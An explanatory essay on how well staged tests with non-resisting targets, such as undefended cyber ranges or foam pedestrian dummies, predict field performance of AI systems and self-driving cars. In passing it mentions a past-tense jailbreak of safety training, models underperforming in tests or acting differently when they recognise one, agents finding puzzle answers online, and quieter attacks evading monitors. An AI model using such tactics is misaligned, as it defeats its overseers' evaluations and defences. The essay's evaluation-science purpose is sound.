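# Do staged tests on cooperative targets predict how AI performs in the real world?

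## What is a cooperative target, and what can a staged test be asked to predict?

Companies and governments base decisions about AI systems partly on tests, and many of those tests are staged exercises, in which the testers build or control the setting and fix the goal and rules beforehand. For example, a car brakes for a foam pedestrian on a closed track, a diagnostic program reads a folder of old scans, or a booking agent deals with a language model that plays the customer. Such exercises are safe, fairly cheap and easy to repeat. But the targets in them do little or nothing to resist, while real people, security teams and criminals often resist.

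In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had directed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems. The same limit applies whenever testers supply the other party in a test. For example, a foam pedestrian never turns back halfway across the road, so a perfect record of braking for it doesn't show what the car would do if a person turned back.

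The *target* is whatever the system under test acts on, such as a network, a pedestrian, a patient's case, a customer, or a safeguard that an attacker tries to get past. *Field performance* is how the system does in ordinary use, outside any test. A *cooperative target* either does not react to the system or reacts only in ways that let the test run as planned, whether or not anyone intends it to cooperate.

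### A scale of resistance

Targets differ in how much they push back, and it helps to have names for the levels.

| Level | What the target does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | Does not react to the system at all | Archived scans with known diagnoses |
| Scripted | Follows a fixed plan or fixed rules, whatever the system is trying to achieve | A foam pedestrian that a motor pulls across a test track |
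| Reacting, not hostile | Responds to what the system does, without trying to stop it | A simulated user: a language model that plays an airline customer |
| Actively defending | Watches for the system's actions during the test and tries to stop them | A security team that monitors a network and cuts off intruders |
| Adapting over time | Studies the system and changes tactics in response | A fraudster who rewords a request each time a chatbot refuses it |

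An undefended practice network counts as scripted because its machines return whatever their software dictates and nothing in it treats an intruder's commands as an attack. The boundary of "cooperative" falls in the middle of the table, because a target can wreck a plan without being hostile. A simulated customer who patiently supplies a booking number is cooperative, but a real customer may get annoyed and hang up.

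Resistance is also different from difficulty. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, which made it a much harder target than the April one. But no security team was watching it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, so it still offered less resistance than an actively defended network.

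At the top level, an adversary needs time to adapt as well as hostile intent. A defender in a one-day exercise works with the tools at hand, whereas an adaptive adversary can fail and return days later with a different method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. A test using only a fixed list of present-tense requests would have missed this weakness.

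### Four predictions that readers confuse

When a system passes a staged exercise, people use the result to make at least four different forecasts, each of which requires different evidence.

The least demanding prediction is that the system can do the task at all. One genuine success proves this for the kind of target tested. AISI made this kind of claim in April when it called Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The system had completed three of ten runs, which was more than enough to support the claim. Failure is much weaker evidence that a system can't do the task. A system that fails all ten independent attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It might also have succeeded with a better prompt or a larger computing budget. Bengio and colleagues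 point out more generally that results depend so heavily on the particular examples and prompts that testers struggle to prove a system cannot do something dangerous.

Predicting how often the system will succeed is harder, because it requires repeated runs on cases that resemble the ones in the field. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report by the security firm Irregular, found that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a separate set of longer attack scenarios. The first result is not a 91% success rate, because a challenge counted as solved even if the model failed on other attempts. The length of task a model can complete also depends on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best agents of 2025 completed software tasks of just over two hours half the time, but reached 80% only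 on tasks of about 25 minutes. Models have since gone well past both lengths.

Whether it is more useful to predict if an AI can succeed at all or how often it will succeed depends on who bears the consequences of failure. Suppose an attacker's tool works three times in ten. If failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker and the attempts are independent, ten tries give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts a defender who shuts the attacker out for good, the chance stays at 30%. A test on an undefended range measures the tool under the first set of conditions. A hospital needs to know the success rate from the start, because reading three scans correctly doesn't make up for misreading seven others.

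A staged test can also be used to predict which of two systems is better. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten. Both can finish it, but the runs cannot rank them, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. On AISI's short expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored higher, with 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Testers often don't check whether their results are precise enough to support a comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

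More runs would narrow the intervals but would not make the comparison valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that putting two systems through the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison, since the procedure may fail to measure the intended quality in one of them. Still, rankings can be more reliable than scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) examines ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Models' accuracy on ImageNet does not carry over reliably to other image collections, but their ranking largely does. Someone choosing between two models could therefore use such a test, even though its scores would mislead someone deciding whether either model is good enough.

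The last forecast is about how fast the ability grows, which requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, as degrees do on a thermometer. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has this property, so going from 40% to 50% on a test may be a small gain or an enormous one. The research group METR offered a partial solution in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its "50% time horizon" is the time that humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This is measured in hours, but each further hour may not be the same gain in ability. The tasks are also tidier than real work, and Bengio and colleagues note that they leave out incomplete information and coordination with others. The trend is therefore good evidence about tidy tasks but weaker evidence about messy ones.

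Undefended exercises also stop being useful for ranking the best models or tracking their progress once those models all complete them every time, because scores can't rise further even if ability does. AISI expected this in April and gave it as a reason to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

### Kinds of validity

Researchers who study testing borrow most of their vocabulary for these problems from psychology and education. The central idea, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to machine learning, is that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and only loosely of the test. We can't say whether a test is valid without specifying what it is meant to test and which decision it will inform. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions that lead from the score to it, collect evidence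 for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

A test has *internal validity* if its result came about for the reason the testers suppose. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read agents' step-by-step records and found that some had "solved" hacking puzzles by finding the answers in online blogs. The term has a more causal sense in trials that compare people with and without AI help, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains. In those trials, the typical failure is that members of the control group quietly use the AI anyway.

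A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is named after. If testers supply the legal texts, a model may score well on a "legal reasoning" test without cheating and still be poor at finding the relevant law itself.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Most concerns about cooperative targets are about external validity, because an exercise may accurately measure a real ability and still leave out whatever would defeat it in the field. For example, an attack that works in a test where alarms have no consequences may fail in a setting where the first alarm ends it.

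*Predictive validity* is narrower and more demanding than external validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment, which can only be established by comparing scores with field records. For a braking test, one would score a range of car models on the track and then check whether the models with better scores hit fewer pedestrians per million miles. People can argue for external validity before deployment, based on how closely the test resembles the field, but they can't establish predictive validity until field records exist.

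Good evidence at each stage does not add up to good evidence for the whole. A developer may show that a model answers legal questions well, and a law firm may show that its lawyers catch most errors in a sample of drafts, yet the two studies may concern different products, different errors and different users. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that someone has to check each join separately: same system, same population, same conditions, same outcome, same period. He also recalls what happened when vendors skipped the evidence altogether. They advertised legal-research tools as free of invented answers on the strength of how they had built them, and a later evaluation found such inventions in more than 17% of queries. (Carrying a result across a join can sometimes be done with a formula, given the right assumptions.)

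### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All of this applies whether a tester wants to measure a system's *capability*, which is what it can do, or its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws this distinction informally. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that assigns staff to tasks. The program may be able to find the most productive arrangement but keep producing worse ones because it favours one gender or age group.

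Researchers also model capability and propensity differently. In the standard model for capability, the chance of success only rises as capability increases relative to the difficulty of the task. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is neither too low nor too high. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, and both earn less on average than they would from the second, even if they can do the arithmetic. In experiments on six families of models, tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other sets, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone.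 The questions were easy multiple-choice items, though, so the results are evidence that one test can predict another, but not that tests predict behaviour in the field.

AISI's April exercise measured capability. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so its success rate doesn't predict how often it would attack a network without being told to. Measuring that requires a test in which the model can attack but isn't asked to, and the result may depend on whether the model identifies the situation as a test.

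### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk. They trace the gap to three causes. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, even a valid benchmark may miss behaviour that matters in use. In one study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, test designers cannot foresee every way a system will be used or every way it could fail.

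This claim is that tests predict unreliably, which is weaker than saying they predict nothing. It covers several kinds of failure. The shortcut is a problem of construct validity and the unforeseen use is a problem of external validity, so fixing one may not fix the other. That is probably why the Report gives no single figure for the gap.

The direction of the error also varies. The Report says that tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, but it warns that models can underperform in tests, so that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. Testers' mistakes can hide abilities too. One case that Kirgis and colleagues collected is a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, which made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was.

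## When should a test result carry over to the field?

A test result can hold in a setting quite unlike the test if the testers know how the two settings differ and have measured whatever the difference affects. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out the conditions under which causal effects carry over from one setting to another, a property it calls *transportability*. Its first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, an analyst can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and average them, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

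For an AI system, the target's behaviour can take the place of age. If z stands for a kind of behaviour, then

$$P_{\text{field}}(\text{success}) = \sum_z P(\text{success} \mid z)\, P_{\text{field}}(z)$$

The formula predicts the success rate in the field by multiplying the success rate for each kind of behaviour by how common that behaviour is in the field, then adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a booking agent succeeds with 90% of patient customers and 40% of impatient ones. If 80% of the customers in the test are patient, the agent scores 80%. If only 40% of real customers are patient, the formula predicts that the same agent will score 60% in the field.

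The calculation needs a separate success rate for each behaviour. An agent that succeeds with 80% of each kind of customer would also score 80% in the test, but it would keep that score in the field. Anyone who sees only the average can't tell these two agents apart. Reynolds therefore argues that a test report has to preserve as much detail as later users will need.

The success rate for a given behaviour must also be the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail if the Los Angeles trial records language skill instead of age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill differ in age, and age determines how they respond to the treatment. Testers of a booking agent could make the same mistake by counting customers who write short messages as impatient. Many real customers write short messages because they are on a phone,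 and the agent may do well with them. The figures alone don't reveal the problem, so someone has to know why customers write as they do. For this reason Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion, not a statistical one.

### When no test target resisted

The formula is missing a value if some behaviour occurs in the field but never occurred in the test. For example, if every test target was passive, nobody measured P(success given resistance), and reweighting the results can't supply it.

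The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with no assumptions about the unobserved cases and working out the best and worst results they could produce. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a system succeeds against 80% of passive targets and that 30% of field targets are passive. The passive targets contribute 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percentage points, to the overall success rate. The other 70% of targets add nothing if the system always fails against them and 70 points if it always succeeds, so field success lies anywhere from 24% to 94%.

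The width of this range equals the untested share of targets, so a thousand more runs on passive targets would make the 80% more precise but leave the range 70 points wide. To narrow it, the testers need either an assumption or a different test. If they assume that resistance never helps the attacker, the top of the range drops from 94% to 80%. A small test on resisting targets would help even if its result were rough. If it showed a success rate somewhere between 10% and 30%, the range for the field would shrink to between 31% and 45%.

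Reporting 80% as the expected field rate also assumes that resistance makes no difference. Manski calls extrapolating on an untenable assumption "wishful extrapolation". Under his more general law of decreasing credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

A wide range of possible probabilities can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a break-in would cost a company 100 units, a defence that reliably prevents it costs 50, and the chance of a break-in is between 24% and 94%. If the company buys the defence, the worst case is that the true chance is 24%, and it has spent 26 units more than the expected loss. If it doesn't buy, the worst case is that the true chance is 94%, and its expected loss is 44 units more than the price of the defence. Manski favours the choice with the smaller worst-case shortfall, a rule called minimax regret.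 Under that rule, the company should buy the defence.

Several incomplete studies can also narrow a range when combined. In Manski's example, data from three doctors put a patient's chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. Organisations that test the same AI system could combine their results this way, but only if their targets resist similarly.

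Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, checked what happens when analysts ignore an untested group. They used a trial that compared a text message offering a home testing kit for sexually transmitted infections with one directing people to a walk-in clinic. They removed the women from the data, then tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Applying the men's result to everyone overestimated the benefit of the kits, because the kits had worked better for men. When the researchers added a model of how women might differ, accurate information about women gave nearly the same estimate as the full data, though a less precise one, while inaccurate information again led to an overestimate.

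The researchers took the accurate information from the data they had removed, so the experiment shows that such information helps, but not that it is easy to get. Zivich and colleagues also point out that leaving out the model is less cautious than it looks, because it means assuming that the difference between the groups is exactly zero. Someone who applies results from passive targets to the whole field likewise assumes that resistance makes no difference.

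### How detection changes scores and rankings

Even weak resistance can greatly reduce the chance of success if it recurs over many steps. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a defender has the same chance, d, of noticing and stopping it at each step. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability (1 − d)^32. That is 52% if d is 2%, 19% if d is 5%, and 3% if d is 10%. A test without a defender sets d to zero, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

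Detection can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A succeeds in 90% of undefended runs but takes 60 actions that a defender could detect, while system B succeeds in 60% and takes 10 such actions. Each system's success rate against a defender is its undefended rate multiplied by its chance of going undetected. All the figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

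| Chance of detection per action | 32-step attack goes unnoticed | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 49% | 54% |
| 2% | 52% | 27% | 49% |
| 3% | 38% | 14% | 44% |
| 5% | 19% | 4% | 36% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.2% | 21% |

The ranking of the two systems reverses when d reaches about 0.8%. Someone who chose between them using an undefended test would pick the worse one for almost any monitored network.

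Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. Suppose half of all networks have no monitoring and the other half detect 10% of actions. About 52% of 32-step attacks would go unnoticed, including all of those on unmonitored networks and about 3% of those on the others. Applying the average detection rate of 5% to every network would give only 19%. But a security team may also ignore one odd login and investigate after five, so the chance of detection may rise as an attack goes on. The number of detectable actions isn't fixed either. An agent may act noisily in an undefended test because noise has no consequences there, and it might be quieter if it had a reason to be.

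### Rare successes and rare failures

Staged tests can understate what a system will do when it has many more opportunities in the field than in the test. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on any one target. A test on 20 independent targets has an 82% chance of recording no successes, and the testers might conclude that the attack doesn't work. But an attacker who tries it on 300 independent targets has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

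This calculation depends even more heavily on independence. If all 300 targets run identical software, and the attack works either on all of them or on none, the chance of at least one success is still only 1%. If they fall into ten groups with identical software inside each group, the chance is about 10%. The expected number of break-ins is three in every case, but when more targets share the same software, break-ins happen less often and affect more targets at once. Targets can also warn each other after the first attempt, which lowers the chance that later ones succeed.

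The same arithmetic limits what a clean safety record can prove. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which covers small medical trials, sets this chance to 5% and solves for p, giving an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For larger samples, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this shortcut the *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

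A car that brakes correctly in all 300 independent trials could still fail in up to about 1% of similar situations, at 95% confidence. If a fleet met that situation 10,000 times a day, it could fail 100 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, which is why proving that a car is safe on the road takes so many miles.

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, so a limit of 1% after 300 clean trials is compatible with a true rate of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, and that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

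The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule's upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of case tested. If all 300 trials used passive targets, and passive targets make up 30% of the field, the worst-case failure rate across the whole field is about 70%, because the system could fail on every target that isn't passive. Estimating how many different flaws a security team has yet to discover requires other methods.

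### Do rankings survive when scores fall?

The best-known evidence that ImageNet rankings carry over better than ImageNet scores comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, using pictures from the original sources and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 83% to 72%.

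The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had had the most tuning. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. The models ranked in almost the same order on the old and new tests.

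Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under larger changes, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data, using scales that gave more weight to gains near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line. For satellite photographs from later years, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it accounted for 88% among models already trained on ImageNet, but 54% among models trained from scratch.

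They also found a serious exception in models that looked for tumours in tissue images. These models could reach 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data. At a new hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently, the accuracy of models that had scored 95% ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The original score was therefore almost useless for choosing among them.

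Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later showed, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that models that perform better on familiar data can perform worse on unfamiliar data. They warn that researchers who choose which models to study by their performance on familiar data will never see this, because they discard the models that would have done best on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one cause. When training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, a model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. This may improve accuracy on familiar data, or at least not reduce it, and then cause errors when those features change.

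*Beyond Random Splits* (2026), a study of drug discovery, suggests that whether a result carries over depends greatly on the kind of change between test and field. It compared how model designs ranked at predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Two tests with unfamiliar molecules produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Each of these rankings had a correlation of about 0.45 with the ranking from a test with unfamiliar proteins, and between −0.73 and −0.77 with the ranking from a test that combined both kinds of change. A ranking that holds under one change may therefore fail when two changes occur together, as they often do outside the laboratory.

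So whether rankings carry over depends on the setting. They carry over best when the new cases resemble the old ones but are somewhat harder for every system, as in Recht and colleagues' experiment. The researchers called it a "benign environment" because nobody had chosen the new images to make a particular model fail.

### Opponents who react to the system

An opponent chooses cases to make a particular system fail, which removes the main reason to expect rankings to hold. A blurred photograph tends to be hard for all image classifiers, but an opponent who studies one classifier looks for images it gets wrong, even if other classifiers classify them correctly.

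Suppose one spam filter catches 90% of ordinary spam but misses every message that contains its text in an image. Another catches only 80%, but its misses follow no pattern that a spammer could discover. Once spammers learn about the first filter's weakness, they can put all their text in images, and its success rate drops to zero while the other's stays near 80%. Average accuracy reflects how often a system's weaknesses come up by chance. When the system faces an opponent, it matters more whether the opponent can find a weakness and use it repeatedly.

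In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four sets of language questions and removed those that were easy for a chosen model, the "opponent". They did this with each of 18 models as the opponent. On one set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The rankings changed with the choice of opponent, and filtering lowered scores most for models built from the same base as the opponent.

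Some of the changes in ranking may be noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places, and the filtering also favoured questions on which human labellers disagreed. Stronger models still tended to come out ahead on the two commonsense sets, where scores stayed well above chance. But the experiment was milder than a real contest in one respect, because all the models faced the same filtered questions, whereas real opponents can prepare different attacks for each system and revise them after every failure.

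Pearl and Bareinboim's mathematics explains why reweighting doesn't solve this. Their simple formula uses the mix of behaviours that exists in the field before the treatment arrives. If the treatment itself changes that mix, the correct weights are the shares that will exist afterwards:

$$P_{\text{field}}(\text{success}) = \sum_z P_{\text{field}}(\text{success} \mid z, \text{system in use})\, P_{\text{field}}(z \mid \text{system in use})$$

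Suppose a fraud detector catches 95% of a common scam and 20% of a rare one, and the common scam makes up 90% of current fraud. The simple formula predicts that the detector will catch 87.5% of fraud. After it is deployed, fraudsters notice that the common scam has stopped working, and the rare one grows to 70% of attempts. The detector now catches 42.5%. The success rates and the survey of current fraud were accurate, but the survey was taken before the detector changed which scams fraudsters used. If fraudsters then invent a third scam, the testers won't have a success rate for it either, and can again give only worst-case bounds.

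Users who mean no harm can have the same effect, though a weaker one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what people type into a language model may depend on the model's responses, the interface and the work they are doing. An average score then can't be defensibly interpreted unless someone can justify the link between the test cases and future conversations. The paper says such a justification is feasible for narrow, well-defined workflows, and proposes that regulators require developers to state which tasks, users, languages and tools their evidence covers.

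### The case for sandboxes, and its limit

Some researchers argue that a sandbox, a closed computing environment for testing agents, doesn't need to resemble the field if the aim is to compare systems. It only needs to give each system the same conditions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* with the example of a wind tunnel. Engineers who compare two wing shapes hold the airflow and mounting constant so that any difference in the results comes from the wings. Real weather would make the comparison less informative.

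Tests of agents need this kind of control because so much besides the model affects the scores. Zhu and colleagues list the prompt, the memory, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools, and the limits on time and computing. One setup may repair a badly formatted command while another counts it as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that trivial changes to a test's setup can flip its result. If two models score 62 and 58 under matched conditions, the gap may reflect a difference between the models. On the live web, the gap may only mean that one model received better search results.

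The argument is sound for the question it addresses. It shows that a sandbox can support the claim that one model beats another *under these conditions*, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly claim no more than that. They also concede that the shared setup isn't neutral, since it may suit one family of models better than another.

Testing systems under the same conditions makes the comparison between them fair, but those conditions can still differ from the field. If systems A and B were tested on the same undefended network, A would rank first, by 90% to 60%. Yet B would be the better choice against opponents who detect more than 0.8% of actions. A ranking carries over when the condition missing from the test affects all systems about equally, as slightly harder photographs did. Active defenders affect some systems more than others, because some make more noise.

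Testers can vary the missing condition, for example by running both systems at several levels of monitoring and reporting how much each score changes. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a separate test of robustness and recommend stating the conditions in advance. They add that no finite set of conditions can show that a system is robust everywhere, and an adaptive opponent will look for the conditions the testers left out.

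## Did track tests and simulation predict how self-driving cars do on roads?

Cars are a good case for comparing staged tests with real-world performance, because police have recorded crashes for decades and US companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal government. The simplest example is automatic emergency braking, a feature of ordinary cars that detects a pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't.

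### Soft dummies and real pedestrians

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a typical track test. AAA, the American motoring association, drove four recent models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing their path at a right angle. A sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the test driver hadn't braked. At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs overall, up from none for earlier versions in AAA's 2019 test.

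The field evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without automatic emergency braking, using models on which it was optional. Equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injury, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). But the system made no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

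The weakness in the dark that AAA found on the track in 2019 also appeared on real roads. According to Streetsblog (2022), pedestrian automatic braking cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads after dark, and IIHS track tests of eight vehicles confirmed the findings. At the time, IIHS rated these systems in daylight, so car buyers couldn't use its ratings to judge performance in the dark. It added a night test six months after the field results. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half got a basic score or no credit.

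The track results are much less useful for predicting how many crashes the brakes prevent. Many real pedestrian crashes happen in conditions the test leaves out, such as on fast roads. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) notes that the same field study found no benefit at 50 mph or more. Suppose the brakes would prevent 60% of crashes in which someone walks across a slow, straight road, and none of the others. If the first kind makes up half of all pedestrian crashes, the total falls by 30%. The track figure would then be double the field figure, even if it were exactly right for the situation tested.

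Tests with a dummy can expose a serious weakness if the testers vary its clothing. In January 2025 IIHS published tests in which a dummy crossed in front of three cars travelling at 25 mph, with different clothing and lighting across runs. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. AAA tested the fluorescent outfits that road workers wear and found that they did no harm in daylight. At night the effect depended on the car, ranging from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. Tests that used only a standard dummy in dark clothes would have missed this weakness, which matters because people who wear reflective strips are often standing in the road.

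Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards star ratings to new cars, has a longer record, though its older scores mostly concern how well a car protects people in a crash. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) found that people in Swedish cars with more stars suffered fewer serious and fatal injuries. Pastor (2013) found that in Germany, cars with better pedestrian scores injured the pedestrians they hit less severely. These studies support using the scores to rank cars, at least between groups with clearly different scores. A star rating doesn't give the probability of injury, which also depends on speed, age and the other vehicle. Crash protection is also an easy case for prediction, because a pedestrian's intentions don't affect how much energy the bonnet absorbs.

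### Fatal crashes, replayed

Testing whether a driverless car can avoid crashes requires other road users who do something dangerous. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, took some of these road users from real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes from the part of Arizona where Waymo operated, then reran them in simulation with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

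Waymo (2021) reports 91 simulations in which the software replaced one of the drivers in a crash. In 52 of them, it replaced the driver who created the danger (the initiator) and avoided every crash, mainly through ordinary driving such as keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react (the responder) and avoided 82% of the crashes.

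Those percentages are easy to over-read because the study began with drivers who had just made a fatal mistake, and a car that obeys traffic law will do better than they did almost by definition. Waymo had acknowledged a similar point a year earlier in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which says that if comparison with drivers at their worst were the only test, the safety of automated cars would not be in question. The sample also contains no crash that a human would have avoided and the software would have caused, so it can show which human crashes the software would prevent but can't give a crash rate.

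### An attentive driver as the yardstick

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's other method, which sets a harder standard by comparing the company's software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. No real person drives like this all the time. The model's reaction time is based on data from human drivers and is shorter when the danger develops quickly. The model then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever works best, which a real driver can't do.

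Before launching in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 conflicts of this kind. In one, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. In another, a scooter rider leaves a crosswalk and turns into the car's path. Most began as sensor recordings from a closed track, where staff acted out the scene or a mannequin stood in for a pedestrian. Engineers could then change the speeds and positions to make the conflict more dangerous. The software met the passing standard, which was to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and likely serious injuries in each of 35 groups of conflicts.

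The testers also checked the simulation. They reran about 70 scenes on a track with soft mannequins and let the car continue even if it was going to hit one. They required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. This is good evidence that the simulation didn't make the software look safer than it was, at least with pedestrians and cyclists. The check was only practical with targets that a car can hit without hurting anyone.

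Kusano and colleagues say that the method doesn't predict a crash rate. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often each occurs on the road, the P(z) that reweighting requires. They also chose fewer scenes in which the model driver would easily survive or could never avoid a crash, since those don't help separate good software from bad. That is a sensible way to set a pass mark, but it makes the proportion of scenes that the software survives almost meaningless as a forecast.

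### What happened on the road

The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In an earlier paper, on 7.1 million miles, Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

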